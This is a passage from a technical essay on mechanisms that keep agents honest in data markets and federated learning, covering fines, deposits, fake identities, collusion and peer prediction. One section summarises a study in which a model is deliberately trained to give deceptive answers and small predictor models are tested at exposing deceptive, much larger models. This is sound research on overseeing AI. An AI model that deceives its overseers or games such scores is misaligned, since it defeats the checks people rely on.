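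Suppose the operator buys from one of two providers, and either dataset would improve the model by 10 units. A has a cost of 4 and a quality score of 0.8, so its ratio of cost to quality-weighted improvement is 4/(10 × 0.8) = 0.5. B has a cost of 3 and a score of 0.3, so its ratio is 3/(10 × 0.3) = 1. A wins because its ratio is lower. It would have won with any reported cost below 8, so it is paid 8. Reporting 7 would not have changed the payment, and reporting 9 would have lost the sale. Reporting the true cost is therefore a dominant strategy.

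The same rule gives B a strong reason to inflate its quality score. With a score of 0.9 it would win and receive 4.5 for data that costs it 3. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that providers cannot manipulate either the score or the estimated improvement. But their score rewards clean text, varied topics, novelty and complete labels, and a language model can produce text that has all of these qualities but is useless for training another model. The estimated improvement is harder to fake, but they acknowledge that practical estimates are noisy.

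Their budget guarantee can also fail, because the operator checks only the reported costs against its budget, not the larger payments it owes. If the budget is 3 and two equally useful providers each report a cost of 1, both win. Each is paid 2, the most it could have reported and still won, so the operator owes 4.

If the operator has no independent measure of quality, it may be impossible to make honesty a dominant strategy. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, study a broker that can check each contributor's data only against what the others send. They prove that if every contributor has a dominant strategy, it is to collect nothing. A dominant strategy has to be best even when nobody else collects real data, and in that case the broker has no real data to check a fabrication against. Honesty can still be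 a Nash equilibrium, because comparing two contributors' data is enough to keep each honest as long as the other is.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers have some independent evidence but are not always right. The following derivation extends the ten-agent network example to show how accurate a verifier has to be. It does not come from any of the papers named here.

As before, an honest contribution costs its maker 4, or 3 after subtracting the maker's share of the benefit. A fake costs 0.5 and helps nobody. There is no entry fee. The operator pays *r* for each contribution the verifier accepts and charges a fine of *F* for each one the verifier rejects. The verifier catches a fake with probability *p* and wrongly rejects honest work with probability *q*. Other agents can use honest work even if the verifier rejects it.

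Whatever an agent does, it receives the same benefit from the others' contributions, so that can be left out. Its average payoffs are then:

- honest work: −3 + (1 − *q*)*r* − *qF* = *r* − 3 − *q*(*r* + *F*)
- a fake: −0.5 + (1 − *p*)*r* − *pF* = *r* − 0.5 − *p*(*r* + *F*)
- no contribution: 0

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that honesty is at least as good as faking if

(*p* − *q*)(*r* + *F*) ≥ 2.5

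The 2.5 is what an agent saves by faking. The sum *r* + *F* is what it loses when the verifier rejects its work instead of accepting it, and *p* − *q* is how much likelier that is for a fake. For agents to take part at all, honest work must also be at least as good as contributing nothing:

*r* − *q*(*r* + *F*) ≥ 3

Suppose the reward is 4, the fine is 2, and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of honest work. If the verifier catches half of all fakes, the average payoff is 0.7 for honest work and 0.5 for a fake. That detection rate is barely enough, since the verifier has to catch at least 47% of fakes to keep faking from being more profitable. If it catches only 5%, the average payoff for a fake rises to 3.2, while honest work still gives 0.7. All ten agents would then do better by faking, and the operator would pay out an average of 37 for ten worthless contributions.

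In the second case, the verifier rejects fake and honest work equally often. However large the reward or fine, faking remains better by 2.5, because changing either one changes both payoffs by the same amount. Rewards and fines can favour honesty only to the extent that the verifier can tell honest work from fakes, so they have no effect on this choice when the test is empty, like those on EvoMap, and accepts everything.

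A verifier that is only slightly better than chance can work in principle, but needs very large fines. With 5% of honest work wrongly rejected, these are the smallest rewards that meet both conditions, and the fines that go with them:

| Fakes caught | Reward | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 44.5 |
| 5% | None is enough | None is enough |

In each of the first three rows, the operator pays an average of 3 per honest contribution after fines, so a weaker verifier does not raise its average payment. A weaker verifier does expose honest agents to much more risk. In the third row, an honest agent receives 5.5 in 95% of cases and loses 44.5 in the other 5%.

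The reward has to exceed 3 because honest agents need compensation for wrongful rejections. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) find a similar markup in an auction where sellers report a price and the quality of their data. The buyer tests the winner's data and pays nothing if the result falls short of the claim. With a perfect test, each seller would do best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others did. With a noisy test, a seller does nearly as well as it can by claiming slightly less quality than it has and raising its price from *c* to *c*/(1 − λ), where λ is a limit on the risk of wrongful rejection. Without a fine, the condition for taking part in the ten-agent network has the same form, *r* ≥ 3/(1 − *q*).

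Both adjustments shrink as the buyer takes more data, because the test becomes more accurate. Hu and colleagues recommend a lenient test, since simply comparing measured quality with the claim could reject about half of truthful sellers. Their approach suits large datasets better than a single instruction file or proof, where a verifier doesn't have thousands of samples to average over.

### Cheap identities and deposits

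If an agent can escape a fine by abandoning its name and freely registering a new one, the fine is effectively 0. With a reward of 4 and a verifier that catches half of fakes, faking then yields 1.5 and honesty yields 0.8. Excluding cheats does little more to deter them, because they lose only the old name's standing and have to register again. On EinsteinArena, registering requires solving one small puzzle.

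An agent can also use many names at once, doing honest work under one and sending fakes under twenty others. The fakes then add to its income even if honest work earns more per contribution. In the earlier example with a fine of 2, each fake earned 0.5 on average, so twenty would earn 10. To stop this, the operator has to set the fine high enough that a fake earns nothing on average. If the verifier catches half of fakes, a fine of 3 is enough, and honest agents still earn an average of 0.65 per contribution. If it catches 5%, the fine has to be 66, and honest agents would lose an average of 2.5.

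Counting each participant only once would solve the problem, but that is hard without an authority to vouch for them. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without one, a single participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have similar resources. Puzzles that participants must solve to join depend on this assumption, since someone with a thousand times the computing power can solve a thousand times as many.

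Reputation can give agents a reason to keep their names, but it leaves newcomers worse off. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. A cheat that changes its name has to go through this treatment again. Honest newcomers go through it too, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one in a large population whose members meet at random, can change names and occasionally make mistakes.

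The usual solution is to require a deposit for each name before it can contribute. The operator keeps the deposit if the verifier rejects the work and returns it if the agent leaves in good standing. The operator can therefore collect the fine from a stranger, and an agent that sends fakes under twenty names must make twenty deposits. Unlike a puzzle, a deposit does not use up resources.

But newcomers have to pay the deposit before they have earned anything. With a verifier that catches 10% of fakes, the deposit would be 44.5, about eleven times the cost of the work it secures. An honest newcomer would have a one-in-twenty chance of losing it on its first contribution, and might be unable to afford another. The operator could instead withhold a newcomer's early rewards until they cover the deposit. The newcomer would then need no savings, but would pay its dues by working unpaid at first.

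Deposits also favour rich participants, who can still afford many names. Participants must trust whoever holds the deposits, because an operator that rejects good work keeps both the reward and the deposit. When verification is weak, deposits must be large, which gives a dishonest operator more to gain.

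## Sabotage by competitors, and payments that restore honesty

An agent that fakes its work to save effort harms the others only as a side effect, but a competitor may want to harm them. For example, two online shops that train a recommendation model together both benefit from a better model, but each also benefits if the other's copy is worse. Such a competitor is still rational rather than malicious because it weighs the damage it does against its own gains and losses, so an operator can influence it with payments.

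### Why competitors distort their estimates

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, analyse this conflict in a simple game. Each of *N* agents wants to know the same unknown average, for instance what customers spend in a month. Each has a sample of its own and sends the sample's mean to a server, which averages the messages and returns the result to everyone. Before sending its message, an agent may add random noise, a fixed bias or both. Its reward is

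(average squared error of the other *N* − 1 agents) − λ × (its own squared error)

where λ is the weight it gives to its own accuracy. With λ = 1, an agent cares as much about being right as about its rivals being wrong.

An agent that distorts its message remembers what it added. When the average comes back, it subtracts its own distortion, so only the others suffer. They can protect themselves by relying partly on their own data. Suppose an agent gives weight β to its own sample mean and 1 − β to the average from the server. Its expected squared error is then

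(1 − β)²(*s*²/*N* + *D*/*N*²) + β²*s*² + 2β(1 − β)*s*²/*N*

Here *s*² is the expected squared error of one honest sample mean. *D* is the distortion from the other agents, which equals the sum of the variances of their added noise plus the square of their combined bias. The first term is the error in the pooled average, and the second is the error in the agent's own data. The third arises because the agent's data is also part of the pool.

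With ten agents and *s*² = 1, an agent working alone has an error of 1. If all ten are honest and trust the pool completely, each has an error of 0.1. If one rival adds noise with a variance of 100, the error in the pooled average rises to 1.1, which is worse than working alone. The best defence is to give one's own data a weight of about 0.53, which lowers the error to 0.57.

That defence does not discourage the rival. The best β is

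(*D*/*N*²) / (*s*² − *s*²/*N* + *D*/*N*²)

which is below 1 for any finite *D*. However noisy the pooled average is, it still contains some information, so a sensible agent gives it some weight. Any rival can then increase the agent's error by adding more noise, at no cost to itself. This is why the game has no equilibrium in which every agent's distortion is finite: at any finite level, somebody would gain by going further. In the limit, the pool is worthless and everyone is back to an error of 1.

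The result depends on agents being able to distort without limit. Dorner and colleagues also consider agents that can add noise only up to some fixed variance, perhaps because wilder messages would look absurd. Every agent then adds as much noise as it can. For ten agents with *s*² = 1, their formulas give:

| Largest noise variance allowed | Weight on own data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
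| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

An operator that can reject messages outside a narrow range would thus preserve much of the benefit of pooling. But it has to know in advance how much honest messages vary, and everybody in the network would still cheat as much as the rules allow.

### A fine for distance from the average

Dorner and colleagues' remedy is to fine each agent *C* times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and to divide each fine equally among the other agents. They took the idea from peer prediction, which scores an agent's report against the reports of others. The server does not need to know the right answer or who has cheated.

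To find how large *C* must be, suppose one of ten agents adds noise with variance *v* while the others are honest and trust the pool.

- Its message makes up a tenth of the average, so its noise raises each rival's squared error by *v*/100. Its reward rises by the same amount.
- Nine tenths of its noise remains in the gap between its message and the average, so its own fine rises by 0.81*Cv* on average.
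- The noise also moves the average away from the nine others, which raises each of their fines by 0.01*Cv*. The cheat receives a ninth of each, or 0.01*Cv* in total.

The noise therefore gains the cheat 0.01*v* and costs it 0.8*Cv*, so it loses by cheating if *C* is above 0.0125. The same steps for *N* agents give the general condition

*C* > 1/((*N* − 1)² − 1)

For *N* = 10, this is 1/80, or 0.0125. If *C* = 0.02, adding noise with a variance of 5 would bring in 0.05 and cost 0.08.

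The threshold falls quickly as the network grows, to about 0.0001 for 100 agents, because each message then has less effect on the average but differs from it just as much. For two agents, no fine is large enough, because their messages are always equally far from the average and their fines cancel out.

Neither λ nor *s*² appears in the condition, so the operator does not need to know how accurate the agents are or how much they value accuracy. It does need to know how much money a rival's error is worth to an agent. The condition assumes that all agents value money on the same scale as their rewards. If one unit of squared error in its rivals' estimates is worth $1,000 to an agent, *C* has to exceed $12.50 per unit.

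The scheme's budget balances exactly because every fine goes to other agents. If everyone is honest, each agent also expects to receive as much as it pays. Dorner and colleagues prove that an agent does better by joining than by working alone if λ exceeds *N*/(*N* − 1)², provided there are at least three agents and the others take part honestly. For ten agents, the threshold is about 0.12, so even an agent that cares eight times as much about its rivals' errors as about its own would join.

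That comparison assumes that outsiders do not get the result. If the server publishes it, as open networks do, an outsider can use the average of the nine others and has an error of 0.111 instead of 0.1. Joining would reduce its own error and its rivals' errors equally, which benefits it only if λ is above 1. The agents most inclined to sabotage would therefore rather stay out and download the result.

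### Dishonest outcomes that remain

If *C* exceeds the threshold, an agent does best by adding no noise, whatever the others do. Its best bias is zero only if the others are unbiased too, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria also exist but give no example. They argue that agents would find it hard to agree on one, because honesty is the obvious choice. Honesty also gives the highest total reward of any equilibrium if every agent's λ is at least 1.

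The threshold makes honesty the best response when the other agents are honest, but not when an agent has reason to expect them all to make the same error. The fines compare agents only with each other, so a bias that everyone shares incurs no fine. Suppose *C* is 0.1, eight times the threshold, and a fault in common software makes nine agents add 1 to their estimates. If they all trust the pool, the reward function implies that the tenth agent does best by adding about 2.3. The small extra fine is worth paying because squared errors grow faster the further the average is from the truth.

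The proofs also assume that an agent has no information about the right answer beyond its own sample. An agent that can guess what the others will report could reduce its fine by moving its message towards the guess. It could also skip collecting data and send only the guess. If the guess is good, this does little harm, but if many agents do it, the pool contains far fewer real measurements than the operator believes.

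### Noisier results instead of fines

When agents cannot pay one another, or do not value money on a common scale, Dorner and colleagues propose that the server add noise to the result it returns, with a variance of *C* times the squared distance between the agent's message and the average. An agent whose message is further from the average therefore gets a less accurate result. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023) applies a similar penalty to agents that collect too little data or invent it to save costs. Under its mechanism, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, and the agents' errors and collection costs add up to at most twice the lowest possible total.

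With competitors, the penalty has a gap that Dorner and colleagues at first overlooked. An agent can ignore the server's result completely by setting β to 1. The server's noise then cannot affect it, and it can send messages with unlimited noise. Its own error rises to 1, the level of an agent working alone, but its rivals' errors rise without limit. The original theorem did not rule this out. The mistake came to light when the researchers used an LLM in an attempt to formalise their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The corrected theorem requires that

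β < 1 − 1/√(*C*λ(*N* − 1)²(1 + *C*))

In other words, honesty is an equilibrium only among agents that are bound to make some use of the pooled result. Dorner and colleagues point out that a larger *C* brings this limit as close to 1 as desired, so a commitment to improve one's own estimate slightly would be enough. But a larger *C* also makes the result worse for honest agents, because honest messages differ from the average too. For ten agents with λ = 1 and *s*² = 1, the formulas in the proof give:

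| *C* | Error of each honest agent | Limit on the weight an agent gives its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.0125 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the loss of accuracy is small, about the same as losing one of the ten participants, but the theorem applies only to agents that give almost no weight to their own data. In the last row, the theorem covers nearly all agents, but they lose half of the error reduction they could have gained by pooling. Accuracy that the server destroys benefits nobody, whereas money taken from one honest agent goes to another, so fines avoid this trade-off.

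### Many rounds of training

Training a model takes many rounds. In each round, every agent sends the server a *gradient*, an adjustment to the model's parameters computed from the agent's own data. Dorner and colleagues apply the same fine to the gradients in every round and divide it in the same way.

The guarantee here is approximate. An agent's maximum gain from adding noise in one round is proportional to the noise's standard deviation, α, while the fine grows with α². For small α, the gain may exceed the fine, so an agent may benefit from cheating a little. Above a certain level, the fine is always larger, and doubling *C* halves that level. By raising *C*, the operator can keep α below any limit it chooses, whatever the other agents do. If it does, the model's error after *T* rounds falls roughly in proportion to 1/(*NT*), as it would with honest agents.

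The proof covers only strongly convex problems, which have a single lowest point, so it does not apply to training neural networks. It also assumes that agents decide in advance how much noise to add in each round and that they add no bias. Bias is harder to analyse because the damage depends on its direction and on how far training has progressed.

Dorner and colleagues therefore tested the fines on two neural networks. One learned to recognise handwritten characters from FeMNIST, which has 817,851 examples by 3,597 writers. The other learned to classify the sentiment of Twitter posts. Each writer or Twitter user counted as one agent. In each of 10,650 steps, the server picked three agents at random and averaged their gradients. A third of all agents formed a group that added noise, and the rest were honest. Dorner and colleagues set the noise level themselves, trained each network ten times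 and calculated what the noisy group would have earned under different fines. They counted the final model's error only as a gain for the agents, which makes sabotage more attractive than it would be to agents that also needed a good model.

With no noise, the models were 86% accurate on FeMNIST and 68% accurate on Twitter. A noise level of 9 raised the FeMNIST model's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) by 0.042, and a level of 5 raised the Twitter model's loss by 0.079. Noise raised the agents' rewards when there were no fines, but with large enough fines, the noisy group did best with almost no noise.

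Honest agents paid little. On FeMNIST, a fine of *C* = 0.00005 made a noise level of 9 unprofitable. Even with a fine four times as high, 90% of writers paid less than 0.006 on balance when everyone was honest. Fines had to be larger on Twitter, where 90% of agents paid less than 0.034 on balance under the largest fine tested, again when everyone was honest.

Replacing the mean of the gradients with the median, one of the robust methods described earlier, did not remove the motive for sabotage. The noisy group could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. Fines also worked with the median, so an operator can use both.

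These experiments are a good check on the arithmetic of the fines outside the conditions of the proof, but they are weak evidence about how agents would behave. No agent chose its actions, and the only cheating was random noise at a constant level. An agent that could search for the most damaging update within a given distance of the average might do more harm for the same fine.

### Agents whose data differ

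Agents may distort their updates even if they don't want to harm anyone. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that care only about how well the shared model works on their own data. If their data differ, each agent has a reason to exaggerate its updates.

In one of their examples, four agents train a model with a single parameter. Their ideal values for it are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5 respectively, and the third agent's loss rises three times as steeply as the others' when the parameter is off target. If all four are honest, the parameter settles at 1.25. If the first agent triples its gradients, the parameter settles at about 0.94, which lowers the first agent's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third's from 3.69 to 5.39. In a related game of estimating averages, Chakarov and colleagues find that when there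 are many agents and all of them can exaggerate, every agent ends up with a larger error.

Chakarov and colleagues charge for the *size* of an update rather than its distance from the average. In this setting, a fine for distance would also penalize honest agents with unusual data. In each round, an agent pays *C* times the difference between the squared size of its own gradient and the average squared size of the others' gradients. An agent with smaller gradients than the rest receives money, and the payments again add up to zero.

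They prove that if the others are honest, an agent's best gradient is within a chosen distance ε of the true one, and that the agent's gain from cheating is at most proportional to ε/*N*. If the differences between agents stay within fixed limits, the bound on each agent's total payment also shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. Like the earlier result, this one is proved only for strongly convex problems.

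In experiments, they divided each dataset among three agents, one of which exaggerated its gradients by a fixed factor. On FeMNIST and on a task of predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, exaggerating benefited that agent without the charge, but not once the charge was high enough. On the Twitter task, it brought hardly any benefit even without the charge. The charge also worked with median averaging and with federated averaging.

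An agent's gradient tends to be large when the current model works badly on its data, so charging for gradient size will often make the agents that the model serves worst pay those it serves best. In a network of specialised agents, the worst-served agents may be the ones whose contributions are hardest to replace.

The charge can also reward free riding. An agent that sends a gradient of zero pays nothing and collects the average of what the others owe. Chakarov and colleagues exclude this by assuming that agents never shrink their gradients, and suggest combining their scheme with others that deal with free riders. A rational agent would satisfy this assumption only if it valued its influence on the model more than the payment it would receive for sending a zero gradient.

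### Payments without a server

All of these schemes need a server that sees every message and handles the money. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, remove the server. Each agent in their network keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges parameters only with its neighbours. In each round, it averages its copy with theirs, then takes a step based on its own gradient. An agent can cheat by exaggerating its gradient, adding noise to it, or both.

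An agent can also gain a lot by exaggerating here. Under the paper's formula for estimating an average, one agent in a network of ten can eventually reduce its own squared error by 31% by tripling its gradients.

The payments pass directly between neighbours. After each round, both agents in a pair calculate how abruptly each one's parameters have changed course, using the squared size of

θ(*t* + 1) − 2θ(*t*) + θ(*t* − 1)

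where θ(*t*) stands for an agent's parameters in round *t*. This is the difference between its latest step and the one before. The agent with the larger figure pays the other *C* times the gap. Since both already have all the parameters involved, each can check the amount. Chen and Wang use the change between steps rather than the size of a step because it responds more strongly to manipulation than to the ordinary errors of training.

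Chen and Wang also address what they see as a weakness in the earlier schemes. If an agent can gain a little by cheating in every round, its total gain may grow without limit as training continues, and the model may never settle on the right answer. They vary the payments from round to round so that the amount of cheating worth doing shrinks to zero, and the model converges to the exact optimum. Their bound on the gain available in round *t* is proportional to 1/*t*^(*v* + *r*), where the designer chooses *v* and *r* so that they add up to more than 1. These bounds have a finite sum, so the total gain from cheating is limited even if training never ends.

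This finite bound can still be large, because it is proportional to (*v* + *r*)/(*v* + *r* − 1). With the values of *v* and *r* in Chen and Wang's FeMNIST experiment, 0.55 and 0.51, that factor is about 18. The designer can reduce the bound by raising the payments, but Chen and Wang concede that this may make taking part too expensive for some agents. Convergence is also slower than in the schemes that use a server. For strongly convex problems, the squared distance from the optimum falls as 1/*T*^*v*, with *v* below 2/3, instead of roughly 1/*T*.

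In their tests, five agents formed a ring and two of them cheated. On both FeMNIST and the Shakespeare task, exaggeration and noise raised the cheats' payoffs when there were no payments, and honesty became their best choice when payments were high. Payments also prevented much of the damage to the model's accuracy.

Without a server, neighbours can agree on what one owes the other, but no authority can make a debtor pay. Dorner and colleagues likewise say their own scheme works without a server if agents can credibly commit to the payments. Strangers would need deposits that a neutral program can release, which brings back a trusted party in a smaller role.

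### An agent that ignores fines

None of these payments deters a malicious agent, but fines for distance at least compensate the victims of sabotage. If one of ten agents adds noise with variance *v*, each honest agent's squared error rises by *v*/100, and each receives a ninth of the saboteur's net payment of 0.8*Cv*. For agents with λ = 1, this covers their loss of accuracy if *C* is at least 0.1125, nine times the threshold for deterring a rational agent. The saboteur would then leave no honest agent worse off on average, so the scheme would be 1-immune to this attack, as defined earlier.

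This works only if the saboteur pays the fine. The fine could exceed any deposit, because the distance has no upper limit, so the operator would have to reject any message whose fine could be larger than the sender's deposit. The model also remains damaged, which matters if people outside the network rely on it.

The other schemes do worse. Sending noisier results does not punish an agent that has no use for them. Charges based on the size of updates can pay a saboteur. Chen and Wang say that their scheme does not cover malicious agents, which might earn money by consistently using very small gradients. An operator that expects malicious agents therefore still needs a robust averaging method.

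### Agents that shift the average together

Collusion weakens fines for distance from the average, because a colluding group can move the average that the server judges it against. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to withstand small groups, but not one large enough to move the average significantly. They do not prove that the scheme resists collusion.

The ten-agent example shows where the limit lies. The following calculation uses their reward and fines but is not in their paper. Suppose *k* of the ten agents all add 1 to their messages and tell one another, so that each can subtract the whole shift from the result. The honest agents trust the pool, and their squared errors rise by (*k*/10)². A colluder is only 1 − *k*/10 from the new average, and the honest agents, now *k*/10 away from it, pay fines too. Setting each colluder's gain equal to its net fine gives the condition

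*C* > *k*²/(*N*(*N* − 2*k*))

which is the original threshold when *k* = 1.

| Colluders among ten agents | Net fine for each colluder | *C* needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80*C* | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.53*C* | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.31*C* | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.13*C* | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | None is enough |

With six colluders, the net fine is negative, and the honest minority pays the group that deceived it. A single owner who can register agents freely could create all six colluders.

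If there are no more than four colluders, the operator can in principle respond by raising *C*, but this also raises the fines on honest agents with unusual data. An agent whose true figure is 1 above everyone else's owes the same net fine as a lone cheat that adds 1. That fine is about 0.01 per round when *C* is just above the original threshold, and 0.64 when *C* is 0.8. Dorner and colleagues warn that agents that expect to differ from the rest may decide not to join, although their data can be crucial to how widely the model works. They recommend keeping fines as low as possible and using them only among firms that draw their data from similar sources.

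## Scoring honesty when no one can check the answer

Agents can be fined for distance from the average only when a server can average their contributions. But agents also share judgements and arguments, such as a review of another agent's instruction file or a long answer to a legal question. An operator would normally ask a trusted person or model to check these. That gets harder as agents improve, because a judge that knows less than the contributors may be unable to tell a sound argument from a convincing false one. *Peer prediction* avoids the need for a judge by scoring each report on how well it helps predict another agent's report.

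### Paying a report for what it predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) devised the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for people who rate products, papers and proposals. Their numerical example also fits agents that review a shared instruction file. Suppose the file is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reviewer tries it once. A good file works in 85% of trials and a bad one in 45%. Reviewers can't see one another's results, and the operator can't run its own trials.

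The file works in 65% of trials overall. A reviewer's own result is evidence about the file, and therefore about what another reviewer will find. A second reviewer's trial has a 71.2% chance of working if the first reviewer's trial worked, and a 53.6% chance if it failed.

Paying reviewers simply for agreeing would backfire. A reviewer whose trial failed still thinks that the other one's probably worked, so it would earn more by reporting a success. Miller and colleagues instead have the operator turn each report into a forecast of another reviewer's report. The payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what the other reviewer actually reported:

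| Reviewer's report | Other reports "works" | Other reports "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| "Works" | −0.340 | −1.243 |
| "Fails" | −0.624 | −0.767 |

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium because a reviewer expects a higher payment for telling the truth when the other reviewer is truthful. If the reviewer's trial failed, the average payment is −0.69 for reporting the failure and −0.76 for lying. If the trial worked, the average is −0.60 for telling the truth and −0.67 for lying. These payments are all negative, but the operator can add a constant to them without changing anyone's incentives.

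Reviewers also need an incentive to run the trial. A reviewer that skips it and reports a success gets −0.656 on average, only 0.024 less than an honest reviewer. If a trial costs the reviewer 1, the operator has to multiply all payments by more than 41 to make running it worthwhile. The payment for one review then varies by about 37, depending on what another reviewer reports. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging the payment over several other reviewers, which removes some of this variation.

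The operator also needs to know the probabilities, and the reviewers have to agree with them. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities from past reports or asking reviewers for their beliefs before they try the file.

### Agreement without information

If one reviewer always reports success without running a trial, the other scores −0.34 for reporting success and −0.62 for reporting failure, whatever its own trial found. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both reviewers to always report success. This scores higher than honesty, which averages −0.63, and requires no trials. Always reporting failure is another equilibrium, with a lower score of −0.77.

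Miller and colleagues point out that if reviewers fund one another's payments, colluding cannot get them all paid more, though it would still save them the effort of running the trials. The operator can also wait until all reports are in before randomly choosing which reviewers to compare, and hire an outside expert when the pattern of reports looks suspicious.

Another remedy is to reward an agent for how much its report improves the forecast of another agent's report. This improvement is the log-probability of the other agent's report given the first agent's report, minus its log-probability without it. Honest reviewers score 0.015 on average. If every agent always reports success and the forecaster has learned this, it gives that report a probability of 1 either way, so the agents score 0. But if the forecasts were still based on honest reporting, always reporting success would score 0.09,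 six times as much as honesty. The remedy therefore works only if the forecaster learns how the agents actually behave.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model as the forecaster. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Several models, the *participants*, answer independently. The method takes them in pairs, scoring one (the *source*) on how well its answer helps predict the answer of the other (the *target*).
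2. A separate model, the *predictor*, reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question and the source's answer. It calculates the probability of the target's exact answer.
3. The predictor does the same without seeing any of the source's answers.
4. The source's score is log Pr(target's answer, given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
5. The method repeats these steps for all pairs and all predictors, and adds up each participant's scores.

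The predictor can learn the target's habits from the three earlier questions. If the target always gave the same answer, the predictor could predict that answer without the source's help, and the source would earn little.

In one example, three participants answered a question about when a certain rule of evidence does not apply, and one invented an exception involving a mind-reading specialist. Seeing this answer lowered the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, for a score of −16.4. The participant who invented the exception scored −16.7 in total, and the other two scored 34.9 and 33.8.

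Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. The first assumes that participants and predictors start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are distributed. Honest answers and predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives participants a higher score. Some may give them an equal score, because if all reviewers swapped "works" and "fails", their reports would predict one another equally well. Qiu and colleagues state in the theorem that the honest equilibrium is also the best one for the predictor, but their proof covers only participants. The predictor's score is higher when answers are easier to predict, so it would do best if everybody gave the same fixed answer. An operator that trained the predictor on this score would have to watch for that incentive.

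The second theorem lets beliefs differ, within limits, as long as all agents' beliefs are random draws from the same population. With enough participants and predictors, it is very likely that no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by lying while the others are honest. The number needed rises roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. Neither theorem covers participants that coordinate their lies.

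### Results in training and evaluation

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

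The model was 50.8% accurate at the start. These are the results after the longest recovery training, 6,400 steps:

| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after recovery | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

For comparison, the researchers also trained on scores from a model that judged each answer's quality. This worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The result is encouraging for operators that lack a strong judge, but it does not show that the predictor's scores would withstand a model trained to exploit them. The researchers fixed the pairs before training began, so the model could not try out answers and learn which ones fooled the predictor.

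In a second set of experiments, all participants were copies of one model, some prompted to be honest and others to deceive. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Direct judging was worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the predictor's size, and generally worked better the larger the gap. Their explanation is that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on the source, which helps it a lot if honest and misleads it badly if deceptive. They found the same trend with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

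A large predictor can be worse than useless. In another test, Qiu and colleagues calculated the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

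Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so their signs matter more here than their sizes. With the largest predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing candidates on questions with known answers. An operator could do this with easy questions and hope that the choice carries over to hard ones. The method also takes more processor time than direct judging. Scoring two participants on about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge to evaluate one model, and the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of participants.

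### Knowledge that other agents lack

One criticism is that comparing agents' answers rewards them for reporting what they all know rather than what is true. The usual source is *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014), which studies schemes that pay two people for giving similar answers. For example, someone who recognises a woodcock in a picture may type "bird" in case the other person doesn't know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove that such schemes have an equilibrium in which people report only *common knowledge*, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on.

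The outcome can be much worse than a vague answer. One of their examples can be restated with two reviewers of a contribution, who each score 1 if their reports agree and 0 otherwise. The contribution is sound with probability 0.40, has a hidden flaw with probability 0.35, and an obvious flaw with probability 0.25. Reviewer A detects any flaw but can't tell whether it is obvious. Reviewer B detects only obvious flaws, and at first truthfully reports whichever it thinks more likely, sound or flawed.

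When A finds a flaw, there is a 58% chance that it is hidden and B will approve the contribution, so A approves it too. Since A now approves everything, B does best to approve everything as well, even contributions that both reviewers know are flawed. They end up approving every contribution, although 60% have flaws.

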